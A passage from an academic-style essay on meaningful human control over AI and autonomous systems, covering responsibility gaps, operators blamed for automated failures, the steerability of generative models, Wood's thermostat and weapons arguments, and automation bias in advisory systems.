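One remedy is to make commanders legally responsible for whatever the weapon does. Roorda defends this approach, arguing that NATO's targeting procedures are already sufficient because commanders who follow them will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who do not are clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control requires such rules, but argue that a rule requiring commanders to assess a weapon cannot by itself give them the knowledge that part (a) demands. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. Among the things on his list are how its accuracy compares with that of human-operated weapons, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether staff can switch it off immediately and whether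 the enemy could take it over.

The rule also doesn't guarantee part (b), because people who rely on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing an automated system with the help of an AI that left them six, four, two or only one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the AI or its developer was. So if an overseer with only one option feels less responsible, she doesn't seem to hold anyone else more responsible.

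Punishing commanders who lacked the relevant knowledge would also be unfair, and criminal courts might refuse to do it, since they usually require knowledge and intention. No-fault compensation avoids this problem and at least pays the victims. But *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that liability schemes do not punish risky behaviour that happens to cause no harm, and that a rich company can just pay. Rules still help, because a commander who expects to face a court has a good reason to demand proper training, but if the army offers none, they only make the commander more afraid of punishment.

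### Blame that falls on the nearest operator

A rule can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

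In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and just over four minutes later the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. News reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points to other causes. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they mainly monitored the systems.

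This last point limits van den Hoven's duty to check. A pilot who inspects his cockpit before take-off is unlikely to discover that he has lost the skill of recovering from a stall, or never properly learned it. Some of the responsibility therefore traces back to the airline or regulator, which could find out by testing pilots.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her. The Volvo's built-in automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber's self-driving mode disabled it. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges, which she later did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blaming the driver is too simple, because Uber had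 chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. The driver bore some blame, since her job was to watch the road, but others had more control over how dangerous the car was.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had traced them to the software.

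Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common it is. Some broader evidence comes from *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed documented accidents and found a mismatch between the responsibility people assign to humans and their ability to fulfil their role. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI share responsibility as a team, people shift it onto the human. This may be reasonable, since the AI can't answer for anything, but it is unfair when the human had little chance of preventing the harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse whose job has become catching a medical chatbot's errors, and who gets blamed for missing one.

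The machine can also shield people from blame. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that when a language model trained on a written constitution fails, people look for the cause in the model and overlook the many people and institutions that shaped it.

These cases show a weakness in the 2018 wording, which requires a person to understand the system and their own accountability but not to have the power to act. An operator who understands both perfectly but has no time to intervene would still meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci largely fix this by also requiring the capacity to fulfil one's role. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets a similar requirement for software teams. After an incident, companies often blame the engineer who approved the action or happened to be on call. If they want that engineer to be responsible, they need to give them the authority to stop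 the system, access to the relevant information, suitable tools and enough time.

### What it takes to understand an opaque model

Part (a) seems hardest to meet for opaque models such as deep neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientists' control over their methods, takes the strict view that tracing fails if one cannot understand how the behaviour unfolds. If we applied this standard to meaningful human control in general, much of current AI would fail it, however careful its users were.

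Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think an explainable system is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. It is not sufficient because the explanation may come only after the harm, and only to a few experts. It is not necessary because people can be responsible for deciding to use something they know is unpredictable. For example, a properly trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission is culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians.

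Their view fits the condition better, since part (a) mentions capabilities and effects, not inner workings. But the condition would be too easy to meet if knowing that a system might do anything were enough. A user should know roughly how often the system fails, in what kinds of cases, and how bad the results could be. The program that sorted huskies from wolves by looking for snow shows that a high test score may not reveal this.

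"In the position to understand" should therefore mean having the information, training and time to find these things out. If Abraham's account of Lavender is right, an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target was not in that position, even if the army's files contained the information.

### Four kinds of gap

How much a person needs to understand also depends on what they have to answer for. The commander may need only a good idea of the risks, but a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to a patient needs more than the program's error rate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accordingly divide the responsibility gap into four:

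| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Nobody involved could individually have predicted or prevented a crash |
| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's own actions to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A private contractor cannot or will not explain errors in a state's welfare software |
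| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that limiting a product's harmful effects is not her job |

Matthias was concerned with the first of these, which he attributed to machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bureaucracies and companies produced similar gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to an organization's actions that it may be unfair to blame any one of them. Learning machines make this worse because they are hard to understand and predict.

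The distinctions help because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Software that explained its diagnoses would help the doctor, but it would not change the manager's mind about her job. The programmers and commanders have a gap in active responsibility before the weapon harms anyone, and there may be a gap in culpability afterwards.

They also show that "at least one human" is sometimes too few. An engineer at the welfare contractor might understand the software and accept responsibility for it, which would satisfy the 2018 condition, while the officials who use it could not explain its decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that civil servants themselves must remain able to explain what their institution does. On this view, tracing has to lead to the particular people who owe the explanation.

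### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think responsibility gaps do not exist. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or someone does indirectly, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. Their argument also relies on tracing. Someone who sabotages a stranger's car may be to blame for the resulting crash, even if they are far away when it happens.

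Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea is incoherent. By their definition, a responsibility gap exists when an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
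3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

The argument works against their definition if one accepts the second step, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mean something else by a culpability gap. In their version, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so blame is not fitting and there is no contradiction. They worry that people who can count on having an excuse have less incentive to be careful. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp has since proposed replacing the concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

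More usefully, the 2023 proposal replaces responsibility gaps with control gaps. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it is a machine that is not a moral agent. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober driver who crashes when the sun dazzles her may have none, because the risk she posed was acceptable.

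Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that those who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to close such gaps, and they see four ways to do it. One is to turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, and another is to give its operators meaningful human control. The other two reduce the risk, so that the machine needs less control. Engineers can add safety barriers, and regulators can restrict where people use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

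This describes the danger in the case of the programmers and commanders well. The control gap exists from the day the army starts using the weapon, and people can look for it before a disaster happens. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also claim, less convincingly, that a control gap in an artificial agent must be due to a failure by the people who built it or made its use possible, and that these people are in principle to blame. The programmers may have had good reason to expect well-trained commanders, and the trainers may have relied on a manual that the programmers thought was clear. Several small, understandable mistakes can together make a weapon dangerous without anyone deserving much blame for the deaths it causes.

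Whether that matters depends on what blame is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate repeats an older one about the importance of reactive attitudes, such as the resentment or gratitude people feel in response to how others treat them. If we hold people responsible only to prevent harm, closing control gaps may be enough. But part (b) of the tracing condition refers to other people's moral reactions, and the family of someone killed by a machine may want a person to answer for the death even if the risk was acceptable.

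## What it is to control an AI system's output

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole system of people and machines. They don't specify what someone has to do to control a particular output, such as a label on a traveller or the wording of a letter. The philosopher Scott Robbins approached this question by analysing the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word. He wanted to list the ways people can lose control of a machine, not find the phrase's one true meaning, because designers tend to deal with one of these ways and overlook the rest.

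### Whose control, and whether it is real

"Meaningful" can describe the human, because not everyone is fit to control a given system. A child cannot supervise a self-driving car, and an adult with no medical training cannot supervise a program that reads X-rays. Uber required safety drivers for its test cars to have clean driving records, take driving tests and complete three weeks of training, but this did not prevent the death in Tempe.

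The word "meaningful" can also describe the control. Tesla tells drivers using Autopilot to stay fully attentive and be ready to take over at any moment. Robbins cites research finding that drivers need an average of 8 to 15 seconds after a warning to grasp what is happening around them. At 100 km/h, a car covers between 220 and 420 metres in that time. A driver who gets the warning 50 metres before an obstacle has hardly any control, despite having a steering wheel and brakes.

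Having enough time to review an output does not help someone who has nothing to check it against. In 2020 the United States revoked the visa waiver of Eyal Weizman, who runs Forensic Architecture, a group that investigates war crimes. An algorithm had flagged him as a security threat, and the analyst handling his case told Weizman he did not know why. To find out whether Weizman was a threat, the analyst would have needed 15 years of detailed travel history, which Weizman could not hand over without exposing sensitive contacts. The analyst was a human in the loop, but he could not confirm or refute the algorithm's label.

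"Human" is just as open to interpretation. It might refer to the designer, the operator, a government or the person the system affects, whom Robbins calls the subject. Subjects usually get the least attention. A cyclist who makes eye contact with a driver at a junction knows the driver has seen her, so she can decide whether to go. A self-driving car gives her no such sign, so she loses some control over her own movements even if the car works perfectly.

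Robbins writes that people can control an AI system's training data, its inputs, its outputs and where it may be used. Training data matters in skin-cancer detection, where researchers found that only 10 of the 2,436 training images with a recorded skin colour showed darker skin. A doctor who knows this can give the program's answer less weight when the patient has dark skin. Inputs matter in hiring, where a program that reads candidates' social media could detect that a woman plans to have children, which an employer is not allowed to ask about in an interview.

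Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter has no control over the training data and only some over the inputs, since the developer usually adds its own instructions to her prompt. Her control is mostly over the output and whether to use a chatbot for the letter at all.

### Should opaque systems make value judgments?

On Robbins's third reading, "meaningful" is a noun, and people should keep control over what is meaningful in life, including what counts as good or beautiful. He uses this reading to argue about which outputs a machine should produce at all.

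Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, divides a machine's decisions into descriptions, "thin" evaluations and "thick" evaluations. A camera system that reports a man, a black bag and an indoor setting is giving descriptions. Calling the man "bad" is a thin evaluation because it only evaluates him, while calling him "suspicious" is a thick one because it both describes and condemns him. Robbins would let the machine report that someone is "solitary" and "loitering", and leave it to a human to conclude that the person is suspicious.

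His reasoning here and in the later *What machines shouldn’t do* runs roughly as follows:

1. To evaluate people or things is to imply something about how the world ought to be.
2. We judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it. If neighbours call a man suspicious only because he is black, they are wrong to do so, even if he later turns out to be a burglar.
3. Present-day AI is opaque and cannot supply the considerations behind its outputs.
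4. So we cannot judge its evaluations.
5. We should not hand evaluations over to something whose evaluations we cannot judge.

Robbins adds that machines lack the moral agency needed to evaluate, and that they might change our values. His *Recommending Ourselves to Death* (2023) examines the second worry in recommender systems. These systems rely on people's past standards and on measurable proxies for what is good, and they can change people's standards. He notes that YouTube changed its algorithm explicitly to "expand our tastes".

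The problem is the step from the third premise to the fourth, because people can often check a judgment without knowing how anyone reached it. Suppose a program labels a student's argument circular. The teacher can reread the essay to see whether the argument is circular, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how someone found it. The reasons that justify her verdict are in the essay, and they need not be what produced the label.

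Robbins could reply that the teacher has then made the evaluation herself and the program has only shown her where to look. That seems right, but it narrows his conclusion. His argument is then an objection to relying on an evaluation that nobody can check, or that nobody does check, as Weizman's analyst did. The teacher would be doing the same if she had 200 essays to mark and stopped rereading them.

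Robbins also thinks we cannot find out how well an evaluating machine works. If a court locks up a man because a program labelled him high-risk, nobody will know whether he would have committed another crime. But courts also release some people with the same label, and researchers can count how many of them reoffend. No count can settle how likely a crime must be before it justifies locking someone up. That part of the label is a value judgment, and Robbins is right that a person should make it openly.

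The third premise also needs qualifying. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* treats control as a matter of degree, and argues that scientists who cannot interpret what a neural network has learned can still control other important parts of the system. Chatbots also offer considerations when asked, although these may not be what produced the answer. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that a machine can give reasons at all. They argue that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent can do it. This matters for someone who has to take the chatbot's word, but hardly for the teacher, who can check the second paragraph herself if the chatbot's text locates the circle there.

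Generative AI makes Robbins's rule hard to apply as it stands. Almost any letter contains evaluations, such as "diligent" in a job reference or "shameful" in an apology, so a rule that restricted machines to descriptions would forbid most of the drafts people ask for. But a draft is only a proposal, and a good deal depends on whether the user adopts each evaluation or strikes it out.

### What the control is for

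How much control people need depends on why they want it. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic complains that calls for meaningful human control rarely say what the control is for, and she distinguishes five purposes.

If the purpose is safety, a human should be placed wherever tests show that a human reduces errors, which may be far from the final decision. If the purpose is responsibility, it may even be assigned arbitrarily, as long as it is clear who has it. Some people think that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, and that a human must therefore make the final decision, regardless of the effect on accuracy. Democratic engagement and consent require that the people affected understand a system well enough to object to it, which Weizman could not do. Davidovic's last purpose is the stability of institutions, for which the appearance of control can be enough. For example, a person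 behind the wheel of a self-driving car may reassure pedestrians without making the car safer. Davidovic does not endorse this as a good reason for human control, but it probably explains some existing human oversight.

The purpose also determines what people need to know. A user who only wants to avoid accidents may just need to learn when not to trust the system, without learning how it works. Someone who will be accountable for the result needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about it.

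Davidovic had automated decisions in mind, and none of her purposes for human control fits the letters in the Christchurch arson case well. Nobody's safety depended on the wording, and everyone knew who was responsible for it. Judge Gilbert wanted to learn something about the woman from the letters she handed in, and her ability to stop them from going out was not enough for that.

### What a prompt leaves undecided

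A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one at random, favoring likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce a different text each time.

Suppose a woman asks a language model for a toast for her brother's wedding. After "Tom has always been", the model might give "the" a probability of 30% and "my" 20%, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. A random draw from these probabilities, rather than a decision by the woman, determines whether the toast continues with "the funniest person I know" or "my best friend", and the rest of the toast builds on that. Image generators typically start from random noise, which depends on a number called a seed, so the same prompt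 with a different seed produces a different picture.

Removing the randomness would not give her control over the toast. A developer can set the software to always pick the most likely token, which makes the toast come out much the same each time, but the model's training still determines whatever the prompt left open.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how open a model's output is with a "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. Alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant, lowers this number, and a more informative prompt should too. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the tuning sharply concentrates the probabilities early in a text, which helps explain why one draft from a chatbot often resembles the next. A user who asks for several drafts may therefore have less choice than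 the number of drafts suggests.

### Five ways to control an output

Tom's sister can do five different things about her toast:

- **Specifying:** she says beforehand what she wants, for example that the toast should tell how she and Tom rebuilt a boat one summer.
- **Selecting:** she asks for several drafts and picks one.
- **Verifying:** she checks a draft against the facts and against what she means. Was it really that summer, and does she think marriage is a voyage?
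- **Editing:** she changes the words herself.
- **Vetoing:** she refuses to use a draft at all.

People can have some of these kinds of control without the others. The operator in Article 36's example, who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, has a veto but no means of verifying anything. Weizman's analyst could verify little more. Editing a generated picture by hand takes much more skill than editing a toast, so people who make pictures depend more on specifying and selecting. Once an AI agent has sent an email, it is too late to edit or veto it.

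Information theory offers a rough way to compare these. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, so three bits settle a choice among eight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the toast is 500 tokens long and the prompt leaves a branching factor of 2. There are then effectively 2⁵⁰⁰ possible toasts, so the prompt leaves 500 bits open.

If the sister generates eight drafts and picks the best, her choice determines at most log₂ 8 = 3 of the 500 bits, and sampling determines the rest. Each doubling of the number of drafts adds at most one bit to her share. To determine all 500 bits by selection, she would need 2⁵⁰⁰ drafts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

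Specifying can settle much more. If adding the story about the boat lowers the branching factor from 2 to 1.5, the prompt leaves 500 × log₂ 1.5, or about 292 bits, unsettled, over 200 fewer than before. A veto settles at most one bit per draft, and less if she seldom uses it. An official who rejects one label in a hundred, and cannot alter the rest, settles on average about 0.08 bits per label. Verifying settles nothing until she acts on what she finds.

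These numbers show how little of a text a user determines by picking a favourite, but they don't measure her control over what matters to her. Most of the 500 bits concern differences she doesn't care about, such as whether Tom is "glad" or "happy" to have found his wife. If she only wants a toast that is funny and short and leaves out his first marriage, eight drafts may well include one that suits her perfectly. A single bit can also be the only one that matters, since the official who rejects one label in a hundred may save someone's life by doing so.

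A measure of this kind can also give the user too much credit. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines the human contribution to a text as the share of its information that comes from the human's input:

contribution = I(x, y) / I(y)

Here I(y) is how surprising the text y would be without the input x, and I(x, y) is how much of that surprise disappears once we know the input. This measure gives a sensible result when a user pastes in her own notes and asks for a tidier version. But if she types "recite the Gettysburg Address" and the model does so word for word, nothing in the text is surprising given the prompt, so the measured human contribution is close to 100%. She controlled the output in the sense that she got exactly what she wanted, but she contributed none of Lincoln's words.

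### How well people can steer a model

Whether users get what they want is something researchers can test. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, call this property steerability and separate it from producibility, which concerns what a model is able to make at all. Their framework splits a user's disappointment into two parts:

best conceivable output − output obtained = (best conceivable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − output obtained)

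Suppose the perfect picture would score 10, the best picture the model can produce scores 9, and the user ends up with one that scores 5. The producibility gap is then 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A better model might close the producibility gap without narrowing the steerability gap.

The second gap is hard to measure because researchers usually don't know what a user has in mind or whether the model could produce it. Vafa and his colleagues solved both problems by having a model generate a picture, showing it to a participant and asking the participant to get the same model to make it again. They then knew what the goal was and that the model could produce it.

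They tested ten image generators, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, with 277 participants and 554 goal images. Participants had five attempts at each image and saw the result after every prompt. Other people then rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and said they would be very satisfied with only 10%. Practice helped little, as the fifth picture was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

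Poor descriptions by participants explain at most half of the mismatch between the goal images and the results. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the picture the model produced from it, so the prompt was often good enough and the model did not follow it.

The team also asked how much of the improvement came from learning. They gave a language model each participant's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. With as many attempts as the humans had, the best variations achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 attempts they achieved 87%. So about half of what looked like skilful specifying could have come from selecting the best of several random attempts.

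A smaller study, with 62 participants and 118 goal texts, tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get a model to rewrite a news headline so that it matched a goal headline. Raters were very satisfied less than a fifth of the time, and the last attempt was no more likely than chance to beat the first. The test was deliberately hard, since participants could not use words that appeared only in the goal headline. The result applies only to specifying what you want. In real life, someone who knows which headline she wants can type it herself, though editing a picture directly is much less easy.

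The most interesting experiment replaced rewriting with choosing. After a first prompt, the system offered two variations of the current picture, and the participant took one of them or kept what they had. In one version, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had taught the system how different from the current picture its suggestions should be. The study used 500 participants and an older open model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. It measured how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first:

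| Method | Everyday images | Abstract tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 62% | 67% |
| Choosing among variations from the trained system | 74% | 71% |

With the trained system, the average improvement was more than twice that from rewriting the prompt. Choosing among three pictures conveys at most 1.6 bits of information per round, far less than a new prompt can. But those choices changed the picture in ways the user wanted, while the longer written descriptions only partly affected the model's output.

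### Side effects

Current models also change things that the user did not ask them to change. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts, for instance to make a text slightly longer and much harder to read. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and measured error as the distance between the requested and actual scores. Random guessing gave a median error of 0.770. GPT-4.1, the best model on a single attempt, still had a median error of 0.429.

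Larger models got better at judging how far to go in the requested direction, but the side effects remained. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, it usually made the text more formal too. Requests that went against this pattern, such as harder to read but less formal, had a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it. A user with ordinary wishes may therefore think she has excellent control, while someone with unusual wishes keeps getting more ordinary text than she asked for.

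More elaborate prompts did little to reduce side effects. Generating many drafts and keeping the one closest to the target helped, which means the model could produce better texts but rarely did. However, each doubling of the number of drafts reduced the median error by at most 0.031. Reinforcement learning worked better in a simpler test with two scales, where it cut a small model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, though some side effects remained.

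### Wanting something one cannot yet describe

The models in these two studies are now old, and more recent evidence is mixed. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) still found that control gets worse as the goal becomes more tightly specified. But in *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of tools for designing visual textures, participants praised Google's image generator Nano Banana for faithfully following the requests they could put into words. Their main complaint was that they often could not describe what they wanted, and they said it was hard to imagine a result before seeing it.

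A user may thus fail for quite different reasons, and *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) asks about three of them separately: she may not know how to get the best out of the system, how to phrase her request, or quite what she wants. Better models could help a lot with the first two. The third is a problem for Vafa's method, which gives every participant a finished goal to aim at. *reComposer* (2026) concludes from interviews that users of image generators discover and develop their goal partly by looking at what the tool produces, so a picture unlike the one they first had in mind may be a success.

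*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool built around this problem. The tool generates many answers to the user's prompt, finds the one to three ways in which their style varies most, and turns each into a labelled slider, such as one for warmth. Sixteen people revised drafts both with the sliders and with prompts alone, using the same small model. They found the sliders less demanding and less frustrating, and rated their own success about the same either way. They liked the changes the sliders offered, but 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for them in a prompt.

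Mallavarapu and Gu take this as a sign that people recognise what they want more easily than they describe it. That is plausible, since most of us know a wrong tone when we hear it. But the participants may also have come to want something because it was in front of them, which is close to Robbins's worry about recommender systems, and we cannot tell which happened from a study of this size and design. The sliders also show only how the model's own drafts differ. If every draft of the toast is sentimental, there will be no slider to make it less so, and Tom's sister will have to think of that change herself.

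## Control set in advance, without approving each output

Tom's sister can read every draft of her toast before anyone hears it, but people often automate a task so that they don't have to be there when the output appears. Kozlovski notes that including a person achieves little if the system works at a pace and scale no person can match. Either such systems are out of control, or people can control them in advance. Wood defends the second view and thinks the tracking condition is an obstacle to it.

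### The thermostat and the sick colleague

Wood sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C), and it switches the heating and cooling on and off all day without consulting him. One day he expects a visit from a colleague with a medical condition who may fall ill in a cold room. He now has a moral reason to warm the office, but the thermostat has no way to register it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

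1. Someone who sets a thermostat has meaningful control over it.
2. The thermostat does not respond to anyone's moral reasons.
3. So a device can be under meaningful human control without responding to moral reasons.
4. The tracking condition demands such a response, so it asks too much.

Wood also imagines a smart thermostat, because a critic might say that an ordinary one is too simple to prove anything about autonomous systems. The smart thermostat estimates how warm he feels and uses machine learning to improve its estimates in ways he can't easily follow. In his example, he wears a thick sweater on the day of the visit, so the thermostat cools the room. He can change the settings only early in the morning, and he forgot about his colleague. Wood says that the thermostat was under his control throughout, but that he failed in his duty. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the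 air controls the gun but not where the bullets land, and uses that control with criminal negligence.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracking applies to a device and its human operators as one system. The thermostat alone can't respond to the colleague's condition, but the thermostat and its owner together can, since the owner would have turned up the heat if he had remembered. Forgetting does not take away that ability. On this reading, the first three steps are true and only the fourth fails.

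The reply works less well if the colleague decides at noon to drop by, because the settings are already locked and the owner and the thermostat together can no longer respond. Wood would presumably say that the owner is still in control, as an archer is after releasing an arrow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness, so they would have to ask how likely such a visit is and how much harm a cold room could do. Their approach seems better, because locking an office thermostat for a few hours hardly matters, but locking the heating on a hospital ward for that long might be unacceptable.

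### Limits on place, time and target

For weapons, Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop, because requiring them in the firing loop too would mean giving up missile defences that armies have used for decades and that must react faster than any human could.

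His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can limit what it does in several ways:

- **Equipment:** a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building.
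- **Place and time:** she can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are at home, and have it switch itself off after an hour.
- **Targets:** she can require several sensors to agree before it fires, and give it a list of markings it must never strike. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she might turn that sensor off.

Each limit rules out many outcomes before launch, although nobody can intervene afterwards. A farmer out late on a tractor may still be at risk. Wood compares this to the risk when a soldier throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. Civilians may be inside, but the soldier still controls the grenade. Wood thinks people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they start.

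He adds two restrictions. Users must understand the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and the system must not keep learning after they deploy it. The second restriction fits badly with his own example of a smart thermostat, which learns in the office much as Matthias's lift learned in its building. The thermostat seems harmless because it can only make a room somewhat too warm or too cold. If so, what a system can do may matter more than whether it learns.

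### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" when people use it to carry out their own decision, and "will-offloading" when they let it decide for them. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of a map has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits, because she knows she can't call it back. By contrast, an analyst who receives a list of recommended targets starts from the machine's answer.

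Starting from the system's recommendation is dangerous because the recommendation frames whatever the analyst thinks afterwards and appears to rest on more information than any person could take in. According to Wood, if analysts come to trust the system more than themselves and simply follow it, they no longer have meaningful control, even though a human approves every strike. He concludes that a system that only gives advice can undermine human control more than one that acts alone.

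He considers the objection that a senior officer chose the criteria behind the list, so the list extends the officer's will. He answers that the user of an autonomous weapon must plan the whole engagement in advance, whereas with an advisory system people become involved only after the recommendation. This underestimates the officer's role, and Lavender is a good example. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later Washington Post reporting and conclude that the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, Lavender may have extended the commanders' will even where analysts offloaded theirs.

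A commander using a fully autonomous weapon can also offload the decision by accepting whatever map square and launch time her planning software suggests. Wood grants that training and design can keep an advisory system from becoming will-offloading. His terms are therefore more useful for describing how a person uses a system than for sorting systems into two kinds.

### Does advice really displace judgment?

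Wood's case against advisory systems relies on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026).

Kahn and colleagues tested the first kind with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

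In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%, including trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Their military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that, and they were already better at the task in the practice rounds.

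Most people ignored the wrong advice, but people can also ignore good advice. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

This is weaker evidence against Wood than it looks, because the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this order reduces over-reliance, and Wood is worried about the opposite order. A common measure of the bias has the same limitation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes it as counting the cases in which someone abandons a correct judgment for wrong advice. That requires a first judgment, so the measure can't detect what happens to an analyst who sees the recommendation first and never forms a judgment of her own.

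Other findings suggest when people are most likely to let advice replace their own judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore check more reliable systems less, though trusting those systems is also more reasonable. Deference does not always last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

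These studies suggest that advice can displace people's judgment, especially when they see it before forming their own view and can't easily check it. None of the studies compares advisory systems with autonomous ones, so the claim that advisory systems can remove *more* control rests on Wood's argument.

### The Secretary Agent

An AI adviser's output goes to a person who can reject it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of oversight assume a similar system, a classifier that gives its output to a human. But much of what an AI agent does takes effect without going to a person first.

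In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) work through the example of a Secretary Agent that handles the professional mail of a woman who leads a research group. It deals with dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, writing routine replies, scheduling or declining meetings, and passing on whatever needs her attention. Whether she controls what it does is a separate question from whether its letters express her.

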